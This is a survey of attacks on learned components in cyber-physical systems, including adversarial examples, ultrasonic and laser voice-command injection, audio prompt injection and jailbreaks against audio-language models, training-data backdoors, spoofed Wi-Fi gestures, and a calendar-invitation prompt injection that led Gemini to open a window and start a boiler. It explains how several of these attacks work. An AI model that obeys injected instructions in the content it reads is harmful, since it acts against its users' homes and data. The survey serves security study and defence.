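# Attacks on the learned components of cyber-physical systems

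## Where learned components sit in a cyber-physical system and how they are attacked

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, drone, factory robot, heating control or water plant, computers sense and act on physical things. Many of these systems now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A learned component may recognise a spoken command, find a pedestrian in a camera image, flag an odd pressure reading or choose a robot's next movement. An outsider can shape the input to each of these tasks with sound, light, printed patterns or text.

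*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes the common structure of cyber-physical systems. Sensors turn physical signals into digital ones, a controller computes a response, and actuators such as motors, brakes and valves carry it out. The sensors then measure the resulting change in the surroundings, and the loop repeats. Its timing must be predictable because a late command can do as much harm as a wrong one.

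As a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its cameras record the scene, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and radar send out pulses and analyse the echoes, a satellite receiver gives a position, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation. Perception software finds the pedestrian, tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, localisation software places the car on a map, and prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will be in a few seconds. A planner then selects a trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Self-driving cars need to know their position to within a lane, so they rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find much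 the same chain in ground robots and drones. A drone relies more on its inertial unit, and its stabilising controllers may run 400 times a second.

Learned components are now used at nearly every stage between the sensors and the controller. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey with the same short title, lists perception, localisation, prediction and planning as the main places. It describes end-to-end driving, in which a single network goes from sensor data to driving decisions, as something for demonstrations. That description is dated, because learned components now make driving decisions themselves. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks end-to-end planners, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models for driving, which turn camera images and text directly into movements.

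### Front end and back end

Here, the front end means the learned components that take people's commands by voice, gesture or natural language. The back end means the learned components that interpret sensor data, monitor the process or choose actions. In a car, the voice assistant that takes the destination is part of the front end, and the pedestrian detector is part of the back end.

Papers divide these systems in different ways. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) divides them into an edge, which touches the physical environment, and a cloud, which stores and processes data on a large scale. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the AI agent, a program that observes, reasons and acts, often with a large language model at its core. It distinguishes the agent's interactions with users, with other agents and with the environment.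 The surface between user and agent only roughly matches the front end, because a language model that takes its owner's commands may also process e-mails and web pages, and an attack on it can then come from the environment.

### Why a learned component is an unusual target

A pedestrian detector's camera takes in whatever light reaches it, and the detector can return a wrong answer even when its code runs as intended. An attacker may therefore need neither access to the computer nor a programming error. Yu and colleagues attribute this exposure to the sensors' position on the border between the system and everything outside it. In an ordinary break-in, the intruder needs both. They get access through, for example, a stolen password or an open network port, then exploit an error in the code that the maker can correct afterwards.

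Shen and colleagues counted the attack methods used in the literature on driving up to 2021. They found that 63.0% of the attacks altered the physical scene, 27.8% sent signals into a sensor, and only 11.1% required access to the software or its development. These shares reflect what academics chose to study, and criminals may choose different methods.

There may also be no faulty line of code to patch. The weakness lies in the function that training produced, which is spread over many numerical weights, none of which is a mistake on its own. Retraining the model helps, but it works differently from patching code.

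### How small changes add up

The best-studied weakness is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output the attacker wants. The idea predates modern neural networks. In 2004, researchers noted that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding words common in legitimate email.

For a definition, take a model with parameters θ, an input x (the pixel values of an image, for instance) and the right answer y. The loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and training adjusts θ to make it small. The attacker leaves θ alone and works on the input, looking for the change η that maximises

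J(θ, x + η, y), where no element of η is larger than ε.

The bound ε keeps the change small, ideally too small for a person to notice. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a linear classifier to show why a small change to each input can be enough to fool a model. The classifier's score is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the most effective attack raises inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by ε × m × n.

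Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, the weights have size 0.1, and the attacker changes each input by 0.05. Each change adds only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, which is negligible, but together they add 5. If the score for a class was −2, it rises to +3, and a logistic classifier, which converts scores into probabilities, raises the probability of that class from 12% to 95%.

Random noise of the same size has little effect. When each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The deliberate change produces a shift about thirty times as large, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. A camera image has millions of inputs, so a detector that works well despite grain and drizzle may still fail when someone computes a pattern to fool it.

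Goodfellow and colleagues treated deep networks, which are nonlinear, as roughly linear around any given input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then takes the place of the weights, and the attack is a single step, η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ). With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. A step equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label a photograph classifier gave to one picture.

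Linearity may not be the real cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined trained networks close to individual inputs and found considerable non-linear behaviour, with more in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which is the opposite of what the linear account predicts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause. The one-step attack succeeds whichever explanation is right. The sum above is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is best read as an illustration of how many tiny changes can work together.

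Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, which cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the rate at 86% to 90%. After adversarial training, more than one attack in six still worked, even though the attacks used the same simple method as the training. The network's average confidence on these remaining errors was 81.4%, so a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would have missed many of them.

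### From pixels to printed objects

All of this assumes that the attacker can set pixel values directly, which someone who sticks a pattern on a wall cannot do. The camera may view the pattern from different angles, at different distances and in different light, and each variation alters the pixels for which the attacker computed the change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that standard adversarial examples often stop working under such variations, and that this had given some reason to think real systems were safe.

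Their remedy was to put the variation inside the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation. Let t stand for one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, so that t(x′) is what the classifier receives when the object carries the pattern x′. The method looks for the x′ that maximises the average, over many draws of t, of

log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)).

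The first term rewards patterns that make the attacker's chosen wrong answer likely. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and λ weights that penalty. At each step the computer draws a fresh batch of transformations and adjusts the pattern slightly to improve its average score across the batch. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly on average, so the search moves away from it.

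For solid objects, the transformations included three-dimensional rendering of the surface and the printer's colour errors. Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle designed this way and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. Making an object work under a wider range of conditions generally required a more visible change. The attack also targeted a classifier that labels photographs, which is easier to fool than a detector in a moving car with several sensors.

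*Adversarial Patch* (2017) dropped the requirement that an attack be invisible. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that, when placed in a scene, can fool a classifier from many angles and distances. The pattern does not depend on the rest of the scene, so other people can download a single design, print it and use it anywhere. In the paper's demonstration, a sticker on a table led a classifier to label the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Later experiments with stickers on traffic signs use the same kind of attack.

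### Four routes of attack

Adversarial examples are one route into a learned component. The sensor reports the scene faithfully, and the model misinterprets it.

In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends the sensor a physical signal, such as sound, light or radio, that makes it register something false. Passive sensors like microphones take in whatever reaches them. Active sensors like lidar and radar emit a pulse and interpret the echo, so an attacker can send a false echo. A sensor's output should be proportional to the signal, but real sensors deviate from this in certain ranges. Yu and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the deviation to inject signals from outside the intended range, as in some attacks on the microphones of voice assistants. Spoofing also works against conventional software. It overlaps with the first route when the attacker designs the false signal for a particular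 model, for example by placing false lidar points where they will mislead the detector.

Components that contain a language model are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into material the model will process, such as a web page, an e-mail or a log, and the model treats it as an instruction. The text can also be on a printed sign in front of a camera. The attacker needs no gradients or special equipment. In their survey, Hatami and colleagues rate the skill required as low and the likelihood as high; for attacks on sensors, they rate the likelihood as medium and the impact as critical. These ratings are their judgements from the literature and are not based on incident counts.

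An attacker can poison a model before the system goes into service by corrupting its training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacks that Shen and colleagues collected include a backdoor in an end-to-end driving model, with the trigger placed on a roadside billboard. The attacker needs access to a data supplier or a training process rather than to the finished car. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that every phase from data collection to operation adds to the attack surface, and *Beyond Crash* (2026) concludes that protection for self-driving cars has to extend to fine-tuning and updates.

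Defences have to fit the timing of the control loop. This point is the most useful part of the survey by Hatami and colleagues, a preprint that concentrates on synthetic media and AI agents. For example, a protective relay in a power grid may have a cycle of 4 milliseconds. One way to authenticate a recording is to compare the faint mains hum in it with the grid's own frequency, which takes 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That is too slow for the relay, although the same check could still authenticate an operator's spoken command. The survey concludes that safety-critical systems should not rely on detectors alone, and that designers should also verify where data came from, test it against physical laws and limit what an agent may do. The relay example supports this conclusion well for systems that must react fast, but less well for slow processes, in which an operator has time to look.

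### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, especially its weights, which let the attacker compute gradients. A black-box attack works without that knowledge. Intermediate cases are called grey-box, for instance when the attacker can see the model's confidence scores but not its weights. Two thirds of the driving attacks that Shen and colleagues counted were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box, so much of the published success assumes an attacker who has obtained the maker's model or an exact copy.

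A transfer attack gets around that obstacle. The attacker designs the input on their own model and uses it against another whose internals they don't know. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes, even when their designs and training data differ. It is less reliable than a direct attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples computed on their retrained network against the original one, the error rate was 40.9%, less than half the rate for examples computed on the original itself.

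### From a wrong output to a wrong action

An attack succeeds at the component level when the model gives the wrong output, and at the system level when the whole system does the wrong thing, such as a car failing to brake or a drone leaving its course. Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of the works they surveyed, defences included, tested only the component. Among works on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% tested the system.

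The gap matters because errors can disappear before they affect the driving. A detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame while the tracker carries the earlier detection forward, or fusion may give more weight to an unaffected sensor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection could have no effect on the driving. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) put patches on the clothes of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian did not affect the car's behaviour in any of the ten runs. Two pedestrians moving in coordination brought the car to a full stop in up to half of the runs, while two standing still had no effect.

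Errors can also grow from one stage to the next. Zhang and colleagues trace a case in which false lidar points imitate a moving vehicle at middle distance, too far away to trigger the brakes directly. If the imitation lasts for enough frames, the tracker accepts it, the prediction module predicts that it will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes hard. Their analysis doesn't cover end-to-end driving, which has fewer separate stages where an error could fade or grow.

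The best thing for an attacker to fake depends on the design of the whole system. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified car that moves between states such as lane keeping, passing and stopped. In each state the attacker has some probability of forcing a chosen action; otherwise the car behaves normally. If the attacker wants to stop a cautious car, a single false obstacle makes it slow down, and the attacker can then bring it to a halt. A car tuned to keep traffic flowing drives around the obstacle, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. This is work in progress on a model of a car, but it explains why a success rate measured on one detector is weak evidence of how the whole vehicle will respond to an attack.

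System-level figures also need careful interpretation. In *Off the Rails*, patches meant to be printable reduced one planner's performance by at most 3.3% on average over recorded drives, although direct digital changes degraded the same planner substantially. *ReasonBreak* reports that corrupted text inputs often led to new collisions or wrong-lane driving in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions determine what it encounters next. In some scenarios the car was already leaving the road without any attack, and the disturbance occasionally reduced the number of incidents, which reflects the poor baseline more than the effect of the attack.

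### Four levels of evidence

Published attacks range from calculations on stored images to crimes, and a single scale makes them comparable:

1. The attack worked on a dataset or in simulation.
2. It worked in a physical test of a component or a research system.
3. It worked in a physical test of a commercial product.
4. Someone has used it with hostile intent, and a record of the event exists.

Each case is rated at the highest level documented for it, so the simulated pedestrians are at level 1 and the printed turtle is at level 2. The level does not indicate whether an attack affected one component or the whole system. The turtle was a physical object but fooled only a classifier, while the pedestrians stopped an entire simulated car. The scale also does not measure danger. An attack may be at level 1 because it would fail outdoors or because nobody has been willing to try it on a public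 road.

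## Voice and gesture commands that no user gave

A voice assistant usually carries out a command, such as opening a garage door, as soon as it has recognised it, without asking the user to confirm. A microphone captures the sound, a learned speech recogniser turns it into words, and ordinary software carries out the instruction. Most assistants wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and phones often compare the voice with their owner's as well. An attacker who gets a command past these stages has much the same control over the house or car as a legitimate user.

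### Ultrasound that turns into speech

People cannot hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and a microphone meant for speech should not pass them to the recogniser. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that many microphones do pass them, and used ultrasound to give commands to phones, smart speakers and a car.

The weakness comes from the order of the parts. A thin membrane moves with the air pressure, an amplifier strengthens the resulting voltage, and only then does a low-pass filter remove the high frequencies. If the membrane and amplifier were perfectly linear, with output always proportional to input, ultrasound would still be ultrasound when it reached the filter, and the filter would remove it. Real parts also add a little of the square of the signal. For an input s, the output is roughly

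A × s + B × s².

The attacker takes a recorded command m, which contains only audible frequencies, and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, so that the loudspeaker sends out (1 + m) cos(ωt). All the energy of this sound lies close to the ultrasonic frequency ω, and nobody hears it. Since cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), squaring gives

(1 + m)² cos²(ωt) = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(2ωt).

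The filter removes the part around 2ω, along with the original tone. It leaves

½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m².

The ½ is a constant, so it makes no sound. The m is the command, now at audible frequencies, and ½m² is distortion. If m peaks at 0.2, the distortion peaks at 0.02, a tenth of the command's peak, but if m peaks at 1, the distortion peaks at half the command's peak. The filter works as designed, but it lets the command through because the command is already within the range of frequencies the filter has to pass.

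Speech delivered by ultrasound is distorted but can still be recognised. On a standard measure of the difference between two recordings, the word "Hey" scored 3.1 when a phone played it aloud and 7.6 when it was delivered by ultrasound. Speech recognisers can generally handle scores below 8.

*DolphinAttack* tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, and nearly all of them accepted the commands. The commands started a video call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode, played music on an Amazon Echo and changed the navigation in an Audi. The Echo also recognised a command to open the back door, but the test counted recognised words and doesn't show that a door opened. The commands worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s, 165 cm on an Echo, 18 cm on an iPhone 7 Plus and 10 cm in the Audi. An Apple Watch recognised the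 airplane-mode command every time against office noise, but only 30% of the time against street noise. The paper is at level 3 because it physically tested commercial products.

Song and Mittal at Princeton worked on the same idea at the same time. According to *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), their attack succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts against an Echo at 2 metres, which is also level 3.

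Turning up the volume does not extend the range much, because the attacker's loudspeaker is also non-linear. At high power it converts some of the ultrasound back into speech, and people nearby hear the command. A later group split the signal among 61 small loudspeakers, each carrying one slice of the frequencies. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports a range of up to 7.6 metres for such an array.

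### Light that a microphone registers as sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) sent voice commands to a microphone with a laser instead of sound. They aimed the laser at the small opening above the microphone and varied its brightness with the waveform of a recorded command. If the brightness is L × (1 + m), where m is the waveform, the steady part L carries no sound and the changing part comes out of the microphone as m. When they sent a 1 kHz tone this way, the microphone produced a clean 1 kHz tone. The method needs no squaring because there is no ultrasonic tone to remove.

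To find out why a microphone responds to light, Sugawara and colleagues opened one and aimed a tightly focused beam at each of its parts. The strongest signal came from the chip that reads the membrane's movement, where light generates an electric current that the circuit processes like a real signal. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped that effect, but a beam on the membrane still produced a signal. They hypothesize that this remaining signal comes from tiny vibrations that the light causes in the membrane.

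The researchers tested 17 products and counted a device as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised all four test commands three times in a row. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus met this criterion at 110 metres, the longest distance the test corridor allowed. Phones needed a beam several times stronger and responded from 5 to 10 metres. In a more realistic trial, the team stood in a bell tower at night and sent commands to a Google Home 75 metres away, behind a closed double-glazed window.

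The most useful part of the paper describes what an accepted command can do. An assistant-enabled garage door opener required no authentication. An August smart lock required a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so a program with a synthetic voice opened it by trying codes in order. At 13 seconds a guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes 36 hours. Through an unofficial add-on, spoken commands locked and unlocked a Tesla Model S and its boot, started and stopped charging, and controlled the climate system. Ford's own add-on allowed remote unlocking and engine start behind a PIN, again with no limit on guesses.

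Sugawara and colleagues say they tested the cars by giving voice commands to a linked assistant, and the lock by having a program speak codes to a Google Home. These tests show what a command does after it is delivered, which the laser results show is possible with light. Combining the two is reasonable because the assistant handles recognised words the same way however they arrive. *Light Commands* is at level 3. The attacker still needs a clear view of the microphone and steady aim, and the device lights up when it accepts a command.

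### Is this only a hardware flaw?

Arguably, both attacks exploit microphones and have little to do with machine learning, since a recogniser built from hand-written rules would receive the same false signal. The ultrasound results partly support this view. Siri recognised commands from 175 cm on an iPhone 4s and from 4 cm on an iPhone 6s, and *DolphinAttack* attributes such differences mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results.

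The recogniser also affects how easily an attack succeeds. On one iPhone SE, Siri recognised ultrasonic commands from 30 cm, while voice search in Google's Chrome browser recognised them from only 16 cm with the same microphone. Facebook's Portal Mini ran two assistants on shared hardware, and triggering "Hey Portal" took six times as much laser power as triggering "Alexa". Recognisers are designed to find words in poor-quality sound, and this tolerance helps attackers, whose signals are also of poor quality. None of these systems checked whether a person had spoken. The laser reached only one of several microphones on each device, and the assistants accepted the command even though the other microphones had picked up nothing.

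Weak speaker authentication helps attackers issue voice commands. When Sugawara and colleagues studied smart speakers, the devices had no authentication to keep strangers out. They had only speaker recognition, which tells household members apart to offer each their own playlists, and it was off by default. Google and Alexa speakers refused purchases by an unknown voice, presumably because they could not tell whom to bill, but let the same voice unlock doors.

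Phones compared voices, but only for the wake word. A phone trained on a woman's voice accepted a command in which a woman said the wake word and a man said the rest. The researchers then trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice and tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service. At least one voice passed on each device. *DolphinAttack* describes a similar trial in which 35 of 89 synthetic voices activated Siri on an iPhone 4s. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the enrolled "owner" was also a synthetic voice.

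The microphone lets the signal in, but the lock opens because the system accepts a stranger's voice. Even with better hardware, someone could still open it by shouting through a letterbox. Encrypting the link between the microphone and the processor wouldn't help either, because it would protect a false command just as it protects a real one. The whole system has to check a sensor's output before acting on it.

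### Sound that fools the model itself

Adversarial audio is an adversarial example made of sound, and it doesn't rely on a flaw in the microphone. Early versions garbled a spoken command so that a speech recogniser could understand it but people couldn't. People could still hear the noise, though, and might well have become suspicious. Other attacks hid commands in music or conversation. *MetaGuardian* (2025) lists this method as one of three covert threats to voice assistants, along with ultrasound and lasers.

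An attacker who uses ultrasound or light to deliver ordinary speech can ignore the recogniser and study the hardware, for instance by buying the same model of phone. Designing adversarial audio normally requires the weights of the recogniser or a closely related model. The two kinds of attack also need different defences, because a better microphone filter does not stop a disturbance at audible frequencies, and retraining the recogniser on altered recordings does not stop ultrasonic commands.

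Older attacks of this kind aimed only to make a recogniser transcribe the wrong words. Many newer assistants use large audio-language models, which take in sound and text together, compose an answer and sometimes operate other software. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 of these models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In their scenario, an innocent user gives the assistant a recording and asks it to transcribe a meeting, say, or identify a song. The attacker has altered the recording without knowing what the user will ask. This is indirect prompt injection through sound, and it is related to attacks that use text the assistant reads.

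The attacker looks for an altered recording x′ such that

Behaviour(M(x′, c)) = B, while Similarity(x′, x) > δ.

M is the model, c is the user's unknown request, B is the behaviour the attacker wants, and x is the original recording. The similarity condition keeps the change hard to hear. The search adjusts the recording until the model's own answer begins with the attacker's instruction. The model then follows that instruction as though the user had given it.

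The attack had to overcome three obstacles. Some of these models first convert sound into discrete symbols, and a hard choice between symbols has no gradient, so Chen and colleagues replaced the choice with random sampling that has a usable one. To make the recording work with new requests, they optimised it over many different requests, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over viewing angles, and increased the model's attention to the altered sound. They also shaped the disturbance to resemble the natural echo of a room, which listeners tend to accept.

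Average success on new requests was between 79% and 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. Altered recordings also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download files and email out a user's information. Both companies publish open models related to their services, so the white-box assumption is less restrictive here than it sounds. The recordings were delivered as data and the consequences were digital, which puts the work at level 1 on a scale of physical evidence, although testing on live commercial services makes it stronger than most work at that level. An agent that could control a door lock would presumably be open to the same attack, but Chen and colleagues did not report testing one.

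Playing the sound in a room is harder because echoes and loudspeakers alter the waveform and can destroy a carefully computed pattern. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) studies jailbreaks, which get a model past its safety rules, and includes simulated room echoes in the optimisation. In over-the-air tests against eight audio-language models, the success rate at 3 metres was 30% to 70%, depending on the model. The rate was much lower without the simulated echoes, and allowing a larger disturbance did not make up for leaving them out. This is level 2, a physical test of models rather than finished products.

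### Older attacks on newer devices

*DolphinAttack* tested phones that few people still carry. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) repeated the ultrasonic attack on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, both from 2022. They added a 3D-printed structure that concentrates the ultrasound and absorbs the audible leakage, which made the equipment small enough for a travel bag. The average success rate was 76% at an average range of 8.85 metres. Without the structure, the same kind of loudspeakers had a range of 2.72 metres. The iPhone 14 Pro was the easiest target, with a 90% success rate at 9.2 metres.

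These figures show that microphones on phones from 2022 still turn ultrasound into speech, five years after the flaw was published. The longer range partly reflects better attack equipment, so it isn't evidence that phones have become more vulnerable. When Ning and colleagues tested the attack on people walking outdoors, the range fell to 6.2 metres for a phone held in the hand at a normal pace and to 4.1 metres for one in the pocket of a brisk walker. Walls, windows and curtains weaken the signal too much for the attack to work reliably. Ning and colleagues also assume that the attacker has already imitated the owner's voice from recordings.

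An attacker can send the signal through furniture when it cannot travel through air. In *SUAD* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues fixed a small transmitter under a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the speech, so the attack generates commands that compensate for this in advance. Median activation rates exceeded 89.8% on six smartphones, and about five seconds of the victim's speech were enough to imitate the voice. The attacker must first attach the transmitter under the table, which is easier in an office than in a stranger's home. This attack and the one from the travel bag are both at level 3.

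An attacker may not need special loudspeakers either. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, used frequencies at the upper edge of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can reproduce. A sound clip from the internet, played on the victim's own phone, can therefore attack the assistant on that phone or on a nearby device. They demonstrated the attack against Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, which again puts it at level 3.

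Systems that use modern language models to process speech can still be attacked through this channel. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, measured how microphones distort near-ultrasound and corrected for it in advance, so that long and complicated spoken prompts arrived intact. They used ordinary loudspeakers and had no access to the target models' internals. With jailbreak prompts, commercial models failed to refuse up to 94% of the time, and listeners could not tell background sound containing the attack from background sound alone. The physical delivery and the commercial targets put this at level 3, but the attack produced only forbidden answers and did not change a physical system such as heating.

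The evidence that light-based attacks still work is weaker. *MetaGuardian* still lists lasers as a severe risk at over 100 metres, which matches the range in *Light Commands*, but the devices behind that figure date from 2019 or earlier. The physics has not changed, and a manufacturer would have to shield the microphone to stop the attack. Only new tests can show whether any have done so.

### Gestures

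Some gesture recognition systems use radio signals, such as Wi-Fi, instead of cameras. A user's hand reflects part of the signal, and this reflection mixes with those from walls and furniture. As the hand moves, the length of the reflected signal's path changes, which changes the phase and frequency of the signal at the receiver. A neural network learns which pattern of change corresponds to a push, a sweep or a circle. Anyone who can produce the same pattern by other means can make the system detect a gesture that no one made.

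WiAdv, an attack from 2022, fakes gestures with a device that receives and transmits at the same time. The device picks up the Wi-Fi signal and retransmits it with a changing phase, so the receiver detects what looks like an additional reflection from a moving body. This is sensor spoofing, but the attacker also targets the learned component by looking for a false movement that the classifier will label as a particular gesture.

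The attacker faces a difficulty here like the one in audio-language models. The processing steps between the antenna and the neural network involve abrupt choices and have no useful gradient, so the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues cannot trace an error back to the radio signal. WiAdv therefore searches without gradients, using two strategies that *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) lists as a constant attack and a greedy attack. It also adjusts the transmitted power and reduces frequency jitter to keep the false gesture recognisable in a real room.

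*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) reports that WiAdv has a success rate of over 70% against Widar3.0, a research system that recognises gestures using Wi-Fi, and describes the attack as robust across different environments. This result is level 2. It concerns one laboratory recogniser, which was not connected to a lamp, lock or car that could act on the false gesture.

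Radar gesture recognition works on a similar principle with a dedicated transmitter. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, the first adversarial attack on it targeted convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, and showed that they were highly vulnerable. Based on that description, the attack belongs at level 1, because it exposed a weakness in the classifier but did not demonstrate a false gesture in front of a working radar. The survey also covers label flipping, a form of data poisoning, and notes that some attacks on the recognition of larger movements, such as walking or falling, also apply to gesture recognition.

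There is far less evidence of attacks on gesture control than on voice control. Since 2017, several independent groups have taken control of dozens of voice-controlled products and reported the models and attack distances. In a few cases, the product controlled a lock or car. For gestures, there is one well-described physical attack on a research system. Gesture control may still be no safer, because a network that classifies radio reflections has the usual weaknesses of learned classifiers, and Wi-Fi signals are as open to outside interference as sound in a room. But nobody yet knows how well a commercial gesture interface would resist attack, and an attacker can usually give fewer commands by gesture than by voice.

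### What stops a false command

The most direct defence against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that rejects ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. *DolphinAttack* provides some evidence that ordinary hardware can nearly do this. The iPhone 6 Plus never recognised an injected command, and its assistant woke up only when the transmitter was 2 cm away. Later iPhones lacked this resistance, so it may have been a side effect of the design. Existing devices are hard to fix because, as *MetaGuardian* explains, the microphone usually sits inside a closed chip that can't be modified, and external filters have practical problems. Against commands injected with light, an opaque barrier that lets sound travel round it would help. The resin in the *Light Commands* experiment protected only the chip, so the barrier would have to cover the membrane as well.

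Software can look for the traces that ultrasound leaves in a recording. *DolphinAttack* trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary recordings from injected ones, and it sorted all 14 test samples correctly. Only seven of these were attacks, all using the same phrase. With so few samples, a detector that misses as many as 35% of attacks is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The test shows that the traces exist but gives very little evidence of how well a detector would work in a noisy kitchen.

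Liu and colleagues used adversarial audio as a defence. Their phone emits an inaudible disturbance that mixes with any ultrasonic command in the microphone and makes the command unrecognisable, without affecting normal speech. It blocked more than 98% of attacks of three types, the best measured result for any of the defences here. However, the result comes from the group that designed the disturbance, and the phone has to keep its loudspeaker on all the time.

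To block commands sent by a narrow laser beam, a device with several microphones could compare their signals and reject any command that reaches only one. Sugawara and colleagues had already found a way around this defence, using a modified laser flashlight whose broad beam covered a whole smart speaker from 10 metres.

Liveness detection checks whether a live person is speaking. A device might look for the reflections and movements that a human speaker produces, or ask a simple random question before it acts. Sugawara and colleagues expect the question to work well against lasers, because an attacker behind a distant window cannot easily hear it, but they did not test this. An attacker with ultrasonic equipment in the same room could hear the question and might answer it. Every extra question also makes the assistant more tiresome to use.

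Speaker verification looks weak on its own. The attacks tested in 2020 needed no recording of the owner, and five seconds of speech is now enough to imitate a voice convincingly. A phone could check the voice throughout the command. That would stop attacks that join two voices, but not a good clone.

That leaves confirmation before risky actions. Unlike the other measures, it doesn't depend on whether the false command got in by ultrasound, light, an altered recording or some other route. Whether it works depends on the implementation. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before it required the phone app, which gives an attacker guessing at random a 0.03% chance against a four-digit code. With the August lock, the same attacker was certain to guess the PIN within a day and a half. Even when guesses are well limited, an eavesdropper can hear the owner say the PIN and reuse it.

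In the car tests, the safeguards that worked did not depend on speech. The Tesla would not start unless its key was nearby. The Ford's engine started on command but shut off as soon as someone shifted out of "Park".

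## A calendar invitation that operates a smart home

An attacker needs no sound if the assistant reads its owner's calendar. Google's Gemini, an assistant built on a large language model, can list appointments, summarise e-mail and control household devices in one conversation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used indirect prompt injection, putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini then opened a window, started a boiler and turned on the lights in an apartment.

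### From the invitation to the window

The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's e-mail address. They send an invitation, and Google Calendar adds it to the victim's schedule if the settings allow. Users can have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and note that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already be a known sender.

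The planted title has no effect until the user asks Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini fetches the list that includes it. The title imitates the end of the calendar data and continues with an instruction to operate a particular device when the user next says something like "thanks". Gemini lists the appointments, the user thanks it, and Gemini opens the window, which the user never mentioned. Nassi and colleagues call this a "half-click" attack because it requires the victim to do something, but only something people do several times a day.

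The paper lists 14 scenarios and describes new demonstrations for 11 of them. Most of the 14 are digital, such as streaming the victim's video through Zoom or leaking e-mail subjects. The researchers used their own accounts, filmed the results and gave no success rates. Their work therefore shows that the chain can succeed against a service in public use, but not how often. The paper prints the same instruction for the lights as for the window, probably because of a copying error, so the video is the better record of the lights test. The attack is at level 3. Neither this team nor the one that later repeated the attack reports anyone using it on a stranger's home.

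### Why the model obeys text it should only read

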